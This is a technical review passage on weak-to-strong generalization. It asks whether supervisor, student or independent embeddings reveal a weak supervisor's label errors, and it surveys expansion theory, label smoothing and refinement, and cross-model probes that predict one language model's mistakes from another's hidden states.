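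Shared wrong answers don't prove that two models' embeddings lack the same information. Both models can answer a question wrongly even if one of them represents the relevant feature but its output layer doesn't use it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A different model may therefore have the missing information, but choosing an encoder from another company doesn't guarantee it.

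### Can people tell from a slice where a model fails?

Even if an encoder groups the right inputs, a person may draw the wrong conclusion from them. Johnson and colleagues tested this in a user study, using errors that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned a network to detect objects in COCO photographs, then used Domino and PlaneSpot to group its failures on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each participant saw the 20 highest-ranked photographs in each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced each group.

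Participants' descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct more often than those based on PlaneSpot's, and only Domino's were correct significantly more often than descriptions of random errors (see the first section). Yet the two methods' groups looked about equally coherent. On average, the descriptions fitted 12.9 of the 20 photographs for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors.

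Domino used CLIP embeddings, and the researchers also used CLIP to check the descriptions. They ranked photographs by how similar their CLIP embeddings were to each description's, then selected the matches by hand. They excluded 44 of the 180 descriptions from the accuracy figures because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. Some of these descriptions may have been of rare scenes, but others may have included features that CLIP doesn't retrieve well, such as the direction an animal faces.

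CLIP also tended to retrieve photographs that were easy for the network. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each description's photographs with others that CLIP had retrieved, and their main findings held when they varied the procedure. The study is good evidence that CLIP can help people find real failures, but it can't show how many CLIP would miss.

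### Names and causes

Naming a slice is useful because anyone can then test the description on new inputs. If a supervisor seems to fail on double negations, someone can collect more of them and check. The new examples would also show whether the original group contained only the failures from a larger set that the supervisor mostly labels correctly.

In *GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a language model first proposes possible causes of failure, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the score rises. On a benchmark of object-detection errors, its precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for a baseline. The benchmark suits the method, though, because experts first described the error-prone groups of objects in words. The researchers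 then replaced every prediction outside those groups with the correct answer, so errors that the experts could not describe did not affect the result.

Some slices are also hard to name with an encoder. A classifier often missed collapsed lungs when there was no chest drain, and CLIP-type encoders handle absence badly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase shifts its embedding in a consistent direction, but the usual similarity score makes poor use of that shift. A naming step like Domino's could therefore suggest "chest drain" for a group defined by not having one.

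A more serious objection is that a name can be accurate and still misstate the cause. In Johnson and colleagues' study, all three people who saw one group wrote that the network failed on broccoli on pizza. The real cause might be the pizza, the small size of the pieces or the cheese covering them. If these usually occur together, errors will increase with all three, and Zhang and colleagues' test could accept any of them. CB-SLICE's land birds were a similar case, since the background alone didn't explain the mistakes.

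Separating the possible causes requires varying them independently, for example by testing the network on large pieces of broccoli on pizza and small pieces on a plate. This can be easier with text, where someone could rewrite each double negation as a plain question with the same answer and have the supervisor label it again. If the mistakes remain, something else about those questions is causing them.

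A wrong explanation of the supervisor's errors may do little harm when the goal is to filter weak labels. Discarding the labels for broccoli on pizza removes the bad ones whether the pizza or the small size of the pieces caused the errors. But someone who collects more photographs of pizza could spend the whole labelling budget without fixing the failures on small broccoli elsewhere.

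## Does the student's embedding space separate the supervisor's errors or absorb them?

The student's embeddings, the remaining candidate, may separate inputs that the supervisor confuses. But if the student can represent the pattern behind the supervisor's mistakes, it can also learn to repeat them. If the mistakes follow no pattern the student can represent, it may ignore them, and its embeddings will then not group the errors together for an auditor to find.

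### Equal error rates, different results

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested how the pattern of errors in weak labels affects the student. For each of several language tasks, they flipped enough correct labels to match a real supervisor's error rate. In separate versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest inputs, on the shortest inputs, or on the inputs about which a strong model was least confident. The students' results varied widely even though the error rate was the same across versions. Students quickly learned to copy errors on the longest inputs, whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

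In a simpler experiment, the researchers embedded science questions with a model from the GPT-4 family and trained linear classifiers on some of the embedding coordinates to act as supervisors. The student was a linear classifier on all the coordinates, so it could reproduce any supervisor's labels exactly. It was barely more accurate than its supervisors. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

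They also tried writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt. The performance gap recovered then fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

A student's capacity alone doesn't determine how much it copies its supervisor's errors. On ordinary weak labels, larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting one another's mistakes, but they left open which mistakes a student would copy. Theories addressing that question followed in 2024 and 2025.

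### When a student must correct weak labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions that guarantee a student will be more accurate than its labels. Each input x has a neighbourhood N(x), a set of inputs that count as similar to it. This could be every input within a certain distance in an embedding space, or every fluent paraphrase of a text. If x′ is a neighbour of x, x must also be a neighbour of x′. A student is robust at x if it gives x and all of x's neighbours the same label.

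Now take all the inputs of one true class that have weak labels. Call an input good if its weak label is correct and bad if it is wrong, and let α be the share that are bad, which must be less than half. The theory requires expansion, which means that the good inputs have many bad neighbours. For every set U that contains more than a share q of the good inputs,

P(N(U) | bad) > c × P(U | good)

where N(U) contains all the neighbours of the inputs in U. If c is 0.9, for example, a set with half of the good inputs must have more than 45% of the bad inputs as neighbours. The condition has to hold only for sets of good inputs that some possible student would label both correctly and robustly.

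The theorem also requires q to be less than ¾(1 − 2α). And the inputs on which the student either disagrees with the weak label or isn't robust must make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class. The student's true error rate on the class is then at most

[2α ÷ (1 − 2α)] × N + D + α(1 − 3c/2)

where N is the share of inputs at which the student isn't robust and D is the share on which it disagrees with the weak label. The first term allows for inconsistent treatment of neighbours. The other two would add up to D + α without expansion, which is true of any student, and a larger c lowers that total.

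The 3/2 comes from a simple count. Let a be the share of the class on which the student corrects a wrong label, and b the share on which it gets the answer wrong despite a correct label. Its true error rate is α − a + b, and D is at least a + b, so the true error rate is at most D + α − 2a. Under the theorem's conditions, the student is both correct and robust on at least three quarters of the good inputs. It gives the neighbours of those inputs the same label, which is correct because they belong to the same true class. By expansion, those neighbours include at least ¾c of the bad inputs. So a is at least ¾cα, and subtracting 2a removes at least 3cα/2 from the bound.

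Suppose 10% of the weak labels are wrong, and the student disagrees with 10% of them and isn't robust on 1% of the inputs. With c = 0.9, the bound on the student's error is 0.0025 + 0.1 − 0.035, or about 6.8%, so the student must be more accurate than its labels. With c = 0.3, the bound is about 15.8%, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Real networks rarely give the same prediction for all of an input's neighbours. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which only requires the student's prediction for an input to match its predictions for most of the neighbours. This version also assumes that expansion still holds after a small fraction of the links between neighbours is removed.

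An experiment on film reviews tested the theory. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from a pretrained sentence encoder, and the neighbours were paraphrases. The table gives the student's highest error rate in five runs, with bounds from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

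| True class | Expansion (c) | Weak labels' error rate | Bound on student's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews, where expansion was high, and none overall on positive reviews. But this is one dataset with two classes, which also differ in how many labels were wrong. Measuring c exactly is impractical, so the researchers estimated it by training many students and taking the lowest value. They also needed true labels to tell which inputs the supervisor had labeled correctly.

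The student's representation mattered too. Lang and colleagues point out that a student which only counts words could reproduce the rule by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring everything else, in which case it would correct none of the rule's errors.

A student can also outperform its supervisor when the theory doesn't guarantee it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training...*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a student to outline cell nuclei in images of rat brains, using SAM, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, as the supervisor. SAM was wrong on 19% of nuclei and the student on 16%. With c at 0.43, the bound on the student's error was 32%, which is higher than SAM's error rate and so didn't guarantee an improvement.

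### Errors that training repairs and errors that clusters reveal

None of these experiments looked for error slices. The consequence for slice discovery described below is an inference from the theory that uses a simple vote among neighbours as a rough stand-in for training.

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 100 negative reviews and wrongly marks 10 of them "positive". We find each review's ten nearest neighbours in the student's embedding space and give the review the most common label among them.

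If nine of each mislabelled review's ten neighbours are correctly labelled negative reviews, a vote among the neighbours corrects all ten errors. But the errors don't form a distinct cluster, because a mislabelled review and its neighbours have two wrong labels among 11, or 18%. With only a few gold labels, that is hard to distinguish from the overall error rate of 10%.

If nine of a mislabelled review's ten neighbours are also mislabelled, the vote keeps the errors. Ten of the 11 labels in the group are then wrong, which a gold set can reveal. With gold labels for 20 of the 100 reviews, chosen at random, we would expect to find two of the ten errors, both in the same small region.

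The outcome can be worse in a real dataset, which also contains positive reviews. A space that ignores sarcasm may surround each mislabelled sarcastic review with sincere positive ones. Those neighbours are correctly labelled positive, so their vote keeps the sarcastic review's wrong label, and the errors still don't form a cluster. This is why the expansion condition compares inputs of the same true class.

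| Most neighbours of a mislabelled negative review | Result of the vote | Is there a cluster of errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled negative reviews | Repairs the label | No |
| Other mislabelled negative reviews | Keeps the error | Yes |
| Correctly labelled positive reviews | Keeps the error | No |

In the first case, we can still find the wrong labels one at a time, since each differs from the labels around it. This is enough for filtering and requires no gold set, but we don't learn what the errors have in common. Slice discovery in the student's space is most useful in the second case, where training is likely to preserve the errors. In the third, we need a different embedding space.

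Once we find a cluster, we could discard its labels, but the student would then have to learn about those inputs from other inputs. Lang and colleagues' second theorem covers inputs without weak labels, and requires them to have enough neighbours among the labelled inputs. Learning this way worked fairly well in the film-review experiment, where the student's error rate on reviews the rule had left unlabelled was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. But if a cluster stands out because it has few correctly labelled neighbours, the student may not be able to learn about it this way. Asking an expert to relabel part of it would then be safer than discarding its labels.

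In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) describe where helpful neighbours come from. They distinguish easy features, which the supervisor can use, from hard features, which only the student can use. The supervisor does badly on inputs that have only hard features, but its labels are mostly correct on inputs that have both kinds, so the student can learn the hard features from those. For example, "Great, another terrible delay" contains both sarcasm and a plainly negative word. A supervisor that relies only on "terrible" will label it correctly, and that label can help the student classify "Great, another delay", which has only the sarcasm.

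In a synthetic experiment, students struggled when few inputs had both kinds of feature. As the share of such inputs rose, the students' accuracy improved sharply and approached that of a model trained on true labels.

To find inputs with both easy and hard features, Shin and colleagues first set aside those on which the supervisor has low confidence, assuming that these have only hard features. They then look for other inputs whose vectors have a large inner product with the vector of at least one input in this low-confidence group. The group is also a guess at where the wrong labels are, and it requires no gold set. But it leaves out any errors the supervisor makes confidently, as it might with sarcasm.

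### Which errors the student inherits

The neighbour vote treats every direction in the embedding space alike. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead worked out how particular directions affect which errors the student inherits. In their theory, the supervisor and the student each learn a linear function of fixed embeddings to predict a number. Each model's embeddings have principal directions, along which a finite sample accurately reflects the whole population. The remaining directions can help a model memorize its training labels but have little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

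For n inputs, let K be the table of inner products between every pair of embeddings, using only the principal directions. Define

P = (K/n)(K/n + λI)<sup>−1</sup>

where I is the identity matrix and λ measures how strongly training favours simple solutions. Multiplying a list of labels by P gives the part of them that the model can reproduce from its principal directions. With P<sub>w</sub> for the supervisor, P<sub>s</sub> for the student and y for the list of true labels, the main result is

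average squared gap ≈ ‖P<sub>s</sub>(I − P<sub>w</sub>)y‖² ÷ n

The gap is the difference between the student's predictions after training on weak labels and its predictions after training on true labels. The term (I − P<sub>w</sub>)y is the supervisor's error, the part of the true labels that it can't reproduce. Multiplying by P<sub>s</sub> keeps the part of that error that the student can reproduce and therefore inherits.

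Xue and colleagues give an example in which the label y has mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor has one principal coordinate, √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ, where ζ is a feature unrelated to the label. The student's principal coordinate is y itself. The supervisor's error is 0.4y − √0.24 ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student reproduces the y term of this error but not the ζ term, so its mean squared error is 0.16, even though it fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training.

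The same formula suggests which embeddings can reveal the errors, although this is an inference. Multiplying by P<sub>s</sub> also gives the predictions of ridge regression, a common way to train a linear probe. So the student inherits the errors that a linear probe on its principal directions could predict, given enough gold labels. A similar probe on the supervisor's principal directions would predict almost none of the errors, because the supervisor's linear output already captures the information there.

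We can add an independent encoder to the example by supposing that it represents only ζ. The results for a linear probe on each space are:

| Embedding used by the probe | Share of the supervisor's squared error it can predict | Does the student inherit that part? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's | 0% | Nothing to inherit |
| Student's | 40% | Yes |
| Independent encoder's | 60% | No |

The independent encoder reveals more of the supervisor's errors, but the additional errors it reveals wouldn't have harmed the student. It would therefore be better for understanding the supervisor, while the student's embeddings would be better for protecting the student.

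The example is unrealistic because the student's embedding contains the true label. It also concerns the size and direction of a numerical error, not whether an answer is wrong. This helps explain why it doesn't contradict Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose probes detected wrong answers from the supervisor's own hidden states. A probe can detect that the supervisor is uncertain without revealing the direction of its error.

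Xue and colleagues tested a related measure, the largest factor by which P<sub>s</sub>(I − P<sub>w</sub>) can scale the length of any vector of labels. Computing it requires no actual labels. They used 150 small transformers to supervise a larger model on predicting properties of molecules, 22 text encoders to supervise a stronger one on moral judgements, and 28 language models to supervise Qwen-7B on questions and product reviews. In all three settings, a higher value was strongly associated with a less accurate student. Among the smaller language models, it predicted the student's accuracy better than the size of the supervisor's representation did. The measure can therefore help choose a supervisor, but it doesn't indicate which inputs that supervisor will mislabel.

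The two theories explain correction differently. Xue and colleagues argue that in the expansion theory, the student corrects wrong labels only by failing to fit them, whereas in their example the student fits them and still does better on new inputs. A student that has memorized its training labels will agree with the wrong ones too, so we can't find those errors by flagging labels it disagrees with. We could avoid this problem by training the student on half of the weakly labelled data and comparing its predictions with the weak labels on the other half.

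### Before and after training on weak labels

Before the student trains on the weak labels, its embeddings reflect only its earlier training, so the supervisor's mistakes can't have distorted them. Training on the weak labels may change the embeddings a lot, because it tends to pull inputs with the same label together, as the discussion of neural collapse explained. If the student learns to call a sarcastic review "positive", its embedding space may absorb the error, with the review's embedding moving closer to those of sincere positive reviews.

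Training on weak labels can also help a linear probe predict the correct labels from the student's embeddings, even if it makes clusters of errors harder to see. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes with correct labels on the last-layer activations of pretrained students, and the probes averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks. When the students had first trained on weak labels, the probes reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%, so training on weak labels first closed 60% of the gap between probing the pretrained student and fine-tuning it fully.

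The best time to take the student's embeddings may be partway through training. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. Embeddings from near that point might have clearer task features and reflect less copying of the supervisor's errors, but Burns and colleagues didn't use them to look for error slices.

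How much the student absorbs the supervisor's errors also depends on the training method. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student still agreed with most of the correct weak labels but copied fewer of the wrong ones.

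For slice discovery, it therefore makes sense to save the student's embeddings from before weak training and compare them with later ones. If an input starts among negative reviews and ends up among positive ones, its weak label may have overridden what the student already represented. That is a reason to check the label, though the student could also have been wrong at the start.

### Smoothing labels over the student's embeddings

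Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the student's embeddings to revise weak labels directly. (This is a different Lang from the one behind the expansion theory.) They first trained the student to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. Where the estimate was above 0.8, they replaced the weak label with the student's own answer. They smoothed the remaining weak labels using the formula

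new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> × label<sub>j</sub>

The sum is a weighted average of the labels in the current training batch. The weight a<sub>j</sub> is proportional to e<sup>z·z<sub>j</sub>/0.1</sup>, where z and z<sub>j</sub> are embeddings from the student's last layer, so the labels of similar inputs get much more weight. These embeddings change as the student trains.

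When a 1.8-billion-parameter model supervised a 14-billion-parameter model, the full method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three benchmarks. The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time.

| Method | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Commonsense reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | 88.10% | 80.85% | 81.37% |
| Smoothing only | 89.86% | 82.28% | 81.36% |
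| Student's own answers only | 90.23% | 83.11% | 83.12% |
| Both | 90.60% | 83.39% | 83.85% |

Removing the smoothing from the full method lowered performance on the three benchmarks by 0.37, 0.28 and 0.73 percentage points. Removing the student's own answers lowered it more, by 0.74, 1.11 and 2.49 points. Used alone, smoothing helped on two benchmarks and made no difference on the third.

The formula limits how much the student's embeddings can change a label, so these small effects don't show that the embeddings are of little use. Suppose a label is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". If nine of ten equally weighted neighbours of a mislabelled negative review have the label 0, the simple vote changes its label from 1 to 0. The formula changes it only to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. It can reverse a label only if the supervisor was already close to undecided, for example by moving 0.55 to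 0.495 when all the neighbours are at 0. Each batch also has only 32 questions, so it will usually not include an input's closest neighbours in the whole dataset.

Stronger smoothing would correct more of the isolated errors, but it wouldn't help with a cluster in which most labels are wrong. The student's own answers could help there if they are already correct for those inputs, but it is difficult to decide when to trust them. Lang, Huang and Li used one set of science questions to train the student's estimate of its own knowledge. The estimate's AUC was 0.89 on another set of science questions but only 0.48 on mathematics problems, which is no better than guessing.

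### Why refining labels has a limit

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied label refinement, a different way to improve weak labels. The student writes new labels, with some of the supervisor's answers in its prompt as guidance. Under their assumptions, both refinement and ordinary training on weak labels leave an error that more data cannot remove.

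They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas, each with its own way of answering. Alignment should change how often the model uses each concept. The student infers which concept is wanted from the supervisor's imperfect answers, so it sometimes picks the wrong one. If the prompt leads it to the right concept 90% of the time, 10% of its new labels come from a wrong concept, however many questions it relabels. That share can fall if the supervisor's answers distinguish the concepts more clearly.

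The same study proves that a different procedure can remove the error in principle. The procedure first separates the concepts in the strong model's output, then uses the weak labels only to decide which concepts to favour. In a small test of teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona, the researchers grouped the model's responses with k-means, chose the group closest to the supervisor's responses, and fine-tuned the model on that group. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas ordinary training on weak labels reduced accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly.

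Applying Somerstep and colleagues' result to smoothing over a graph of embeddings is an inference, because they didn't analyse it, but smoothing has a similar weakness. If every label in a region is wrong in the same way, averaging more of them gives the same wrong answer more reliably. Correcting the error requires other information, such as the student's prior knowledge or a few gold labels.

The persona experiment also suggests that a strong model's clusters can be useful even when the labels are poor. But the clusters in that experiment represented ways of answering, and the supervisor's responses were good enough to identify the right one. For error slices, we can't use the supervisor's labels to find the cluster where those labels are wrong, so we would need the gold set.

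### The missing comparison of all three spaces

None of the studies discussed so far compares embeddings from the supervisor, the student and an independent encoder on the same weak supervisor's errors. Eyuboglu et al. and Plumb et al. compared a classifier's own embeddings with CLIP's, but neither study included a student. Xue et al. used representations from both the supervisor and the student, but they predicted the student's overall accuracy and didn't look for error slices.

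One of Burns and colleagues' experiments would be a convenient place to start. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label ImageNet photographs, then trained a linear classifier as the student on those labels, using embeddings from DINO, the image encoder trained without captions. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. The same kind of student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. One could embed the same photographs with AlexNet, DINO and CLIP, run the same slice discovery method on each set of embeddings, and check the results against ImageNet's true labels.

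That design has two advantages. DINO's embeddings stay fixed while the student trains. Checking which of AlexNet's error slices the student repeats would also test whether the slices found with DINO are the ones that do the most harm. The answer might not carry over to language models, where the closest evidence comes from using larger models to probe smaller ones.

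## Can one language model's hidden states predict another's mistakes?

On ordinary test questions, one language model's hidden states predict another's mistakes about as well as that model's own hidden states do. Hidden states are a model's embeddings at each layer, with one vector for each word-piece. But on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, where a student could correct its supervisor, a model's own hidden states predict its mistakes slightly better than the other model's do on factual questions but not on mathematics.

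Most of these experiments compared models of similar size, and none used a student trained on a supervisor's labels, so applying the results to weak supervision is an inference.

### Own states, other models' states and text embeddings

*Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B questions from five datasets and recorded whether each answer was right. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, while MATH and GSM1K contain math problems.

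They then trained linear probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly. Every probe for a given target was trained on the same right-or-wrong labels, but the hidden states came from the target itself, from one of the other two models, or from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained to embed text. The probes used the state at the last token of the question, so they predicted success before the target had written anything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' probes had an easier task because they used the state at the end of the answer.

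On the full test sets, the target model's own states gave no reliable advantage in predicting its success. For Llama and Qwen, another model's states predicted success on factual questions about as well as the target's own. Gemma's states predicted its own success slightly better than other models' states did, but they were also the best outside source in seven of nine factual comparisons. This suggests that Gemma's states represent questions better in general, rather than that they contain special information about Gemma's own mistakes. On mathematics, the other language models and the embedding model matched the target's own states.

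Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the outside model would succeed and predicting the same result for the target.

### Why the disagreements matter most

Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a student answers 80 correctly. Both are right on 65 questions and wrong on 15. Only the supervisor is right on five, and only the student is right on the other 15. The student's knowledge could correct the supervisor's labels on those last 15.

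Now suppose a probe on the student's states perfectly predicts whether the student will be right but detects nothing specific to the supervisor. If we use it to predict the supervisor's success on all 100 questions, its AUC is 0.71, which looks useful. On the 20 disagreements its AUC is 0, because it scores all 15 of the supervisor's wrong labels above all five right ones.

In general, one model is right on these questions exactly when the other is wrong, so

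AUC for "supervisor is right" = 1 − AUC for "student is right"

An AUC of 0.5 means that the score can't tell which of the two models to trust.

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all kinds of questions and tested them separately on the disagreements. If they had trained only on the disagreements, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the outside model was right and predicting the opposite for the target. With the three original models, the target's own states were significantly better in all nine factual comparisons, and closed roughly 5% of the gap between the best outside source's AUC and a perfect AUC. They still had no advantage on mathematics.

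The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and an outside source. The table shows the AUC of the target's own states minus that of the best outside source, averaged over layers. Each cell gives the difference on all questions, then on the disagreements. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
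| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017* / +0.023 | +0.018* / +0.034* | +0.021* / +0.025* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 / +0.032* | 0.000 / +0.018* | −0.012 / +0.020* |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015* | −0.007 / +0.015* |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 / 0.000 | −0.010 / +0.022* | −0.006 / +0.015* |

For the three smaller targets, this is the closest these experiments come to probing a weak supervisor through a stronger student. If the larger model's states contained everything useful in the smaller models' states, the smaller models' advantage on the disagreements should have disappeared. It remained significant on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on Mintaka it did so only for Llama. On the MATH disagreements, all four targets' own states did slightly worse, by 0.004 to 0.011. The published results give only the best outside source for each target, so they don't show how well Qwen-3-32B did by itself.

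Choosing the best layer for each source, instead of averaging, raised the largest factual advantage to 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA. With the same method, outside states led by 0.09 to 0.145 on GSM1K for the three smaller targets. But GSM1K has only 1,000 questions, and any two of these models disagreed on at most 216 of them.

### How much the advantage is worth

None of the probes did well on the factual disagreements. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.75 on all questions using its own states, and 0.73 using the best outside source. On the disagreements, the implied AUCs fall to about 0.53 and 0.50, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

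The disagreement test is also harder on outside states by design. Anything they reveal about the outside model's own success counts against them, as in the example with the student. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the extra difficulty of these questions can't explain the result, since it should hurt every probe equally. The advantage is good evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information, but it doesn't show how much better a supervisor's states would be at finding wrong labels in ordinary data, where the difference was close to zero.

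The advantage also depends on depth. On factual questions, it was near zero or slightly negative in early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grew toward the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the model trying to recall a fact, which may succeed in one model and fail in another. Mathematics showed no such pattern. They think difficulty there depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent. If they are right, the hidden states from the supervisor's later layers are worth saving for factual labels, but the student's states should work about as well for mathematics.

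Much of what the probes detect seems to be the question's topic. The researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, passed that through the target model, and trained new probes. On the factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On MATH they kept 76%, perhaps because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic, but on GSM1K they did no better than chance. An encoder that groups questions by topic might therefore put many factual mistakes in the same clusters. It would probably be less useful for arithmetic problems, where a phrase such as "savings account" reveals little about how hard the calculation is.

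### Knowing the answer or knowing the supervisor

A stronger model that can answer a question correctly can detect a wrong label because the label differs from its answer. It can also recognize a type of question that the supervisor often gets wrong, even if it can't answer the question itself. Only this second ability helps directly with slice discovery.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran experiments that help separate the two abilities. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on roughly 10,000 records of one model's successes and failures on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The predicting model received only the question in one version, and also the target model's response in the other.

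Without the responses, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. These figures show no advantage for self-prediction, but they are otherwise uninformative. Llama was right on 78.3% of MMLU questions, so predicting success every time would have done as well. The AUCs reveal more:

| Model making the prediction | Model that answered | AUC without the response | AUC with the response |
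|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Given only the question, the two models predicted Llama's success almost equally well. Given the response, Qwen, which had the higher MMLU score, predicted both models' success better than Llama did. It also predicted Llama's success better than its own, probably because it had often learned the right answer to questions Llama got wrong, but usually hadn't learned the answer to those it got wrong itself.

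The same thing happened without any training when Xiao and colleagues asked five small models to judge one another's responses. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.84 on the other four models' responses and 0.79 on its own.

A test with three sizes of Gemma 3 is closer to weak supervision. The 4-billion-parameter model was 68.7% accurate when trained to judge its own answers. The 12-billion-parameter model judged the same answers with 81.7% accuracy, and the 27-billion-parameter model with 83.1%. A stronger student may be much better than its supervisor at spotting the supervisor's wrong labels, at least on questions the student can answer correctly.

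The "generalized" model in the paper's title is Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models together. It predicted whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were correct with an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the same model trained on Llama's record alone. It also did well on two models whose records were not in its training data. To test how much its predictions depended on the answering model's identity, Xiao and colleagues reduced each response to its answer letter and compared versions with and without that model's name. Removing the name lowered the AUC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of its ability seems to come from judging answers and recognizing hard questions, and little from information about weaknesses specific to one model.

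If the student model can answer the questions correctly, we can filter weak labels by comparing each one with the student's answer. This is less helpful for finding error slices. If the student's hidden states only show that a label conflicts with its answer, wrong labels about tax law and wrong labels about birds will be flagged in the same way, with nothing to separate them by topic. The comparison also fails where the student and supervisor give the same wrong answer.

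One of Xiao and colleagues' methods did use an embedding space to find weaknesses. They embedded a target model's past questions and responses, retrieved the five most similar to each new case, and put them in the prompt, marked as correct or incorrect. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUC for judging Gemma3-27B from 0.725 to 0.796, although it didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B. Nearby mistakes were therefore informative, as slice discovery requires. But the method used thousands of past answers already known to be right or wrong. The other results come from fine-tuning whole models, so they show what a model can learn to predict rather than how the errors are arranged in its original embeddings.

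### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

A model has what researchers call "privileged access" when it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on 23,944 examples of its own behaviour and, separately, on the same number of examples of the other's. On new examples, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' result, although the task was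 to predict changes in behaviour rather than wrong answers.

Karvonen and colleagues note that Belinda Li and colleagues earlier found privileged access with the same two models in a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen's group suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that it may appear only once both models have learned the target's general patterns of behaviour, which takes more data when the behaviours are diverse.

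Similarity between models could explain some apparent cases of privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict other models better the more similar they are, with no extra benefit when the models are identical. By that argument, a student from the supervisor's own model family might predict the supervisor's behaviour better than an equally capable student from another family. The student from the same family might also share more of the supervisor's mistakes.

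The input alone may also be enough to predict the answer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which language models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models or better. When Singh et al. scrambled the labels used to define the hidden-state property, so that it no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

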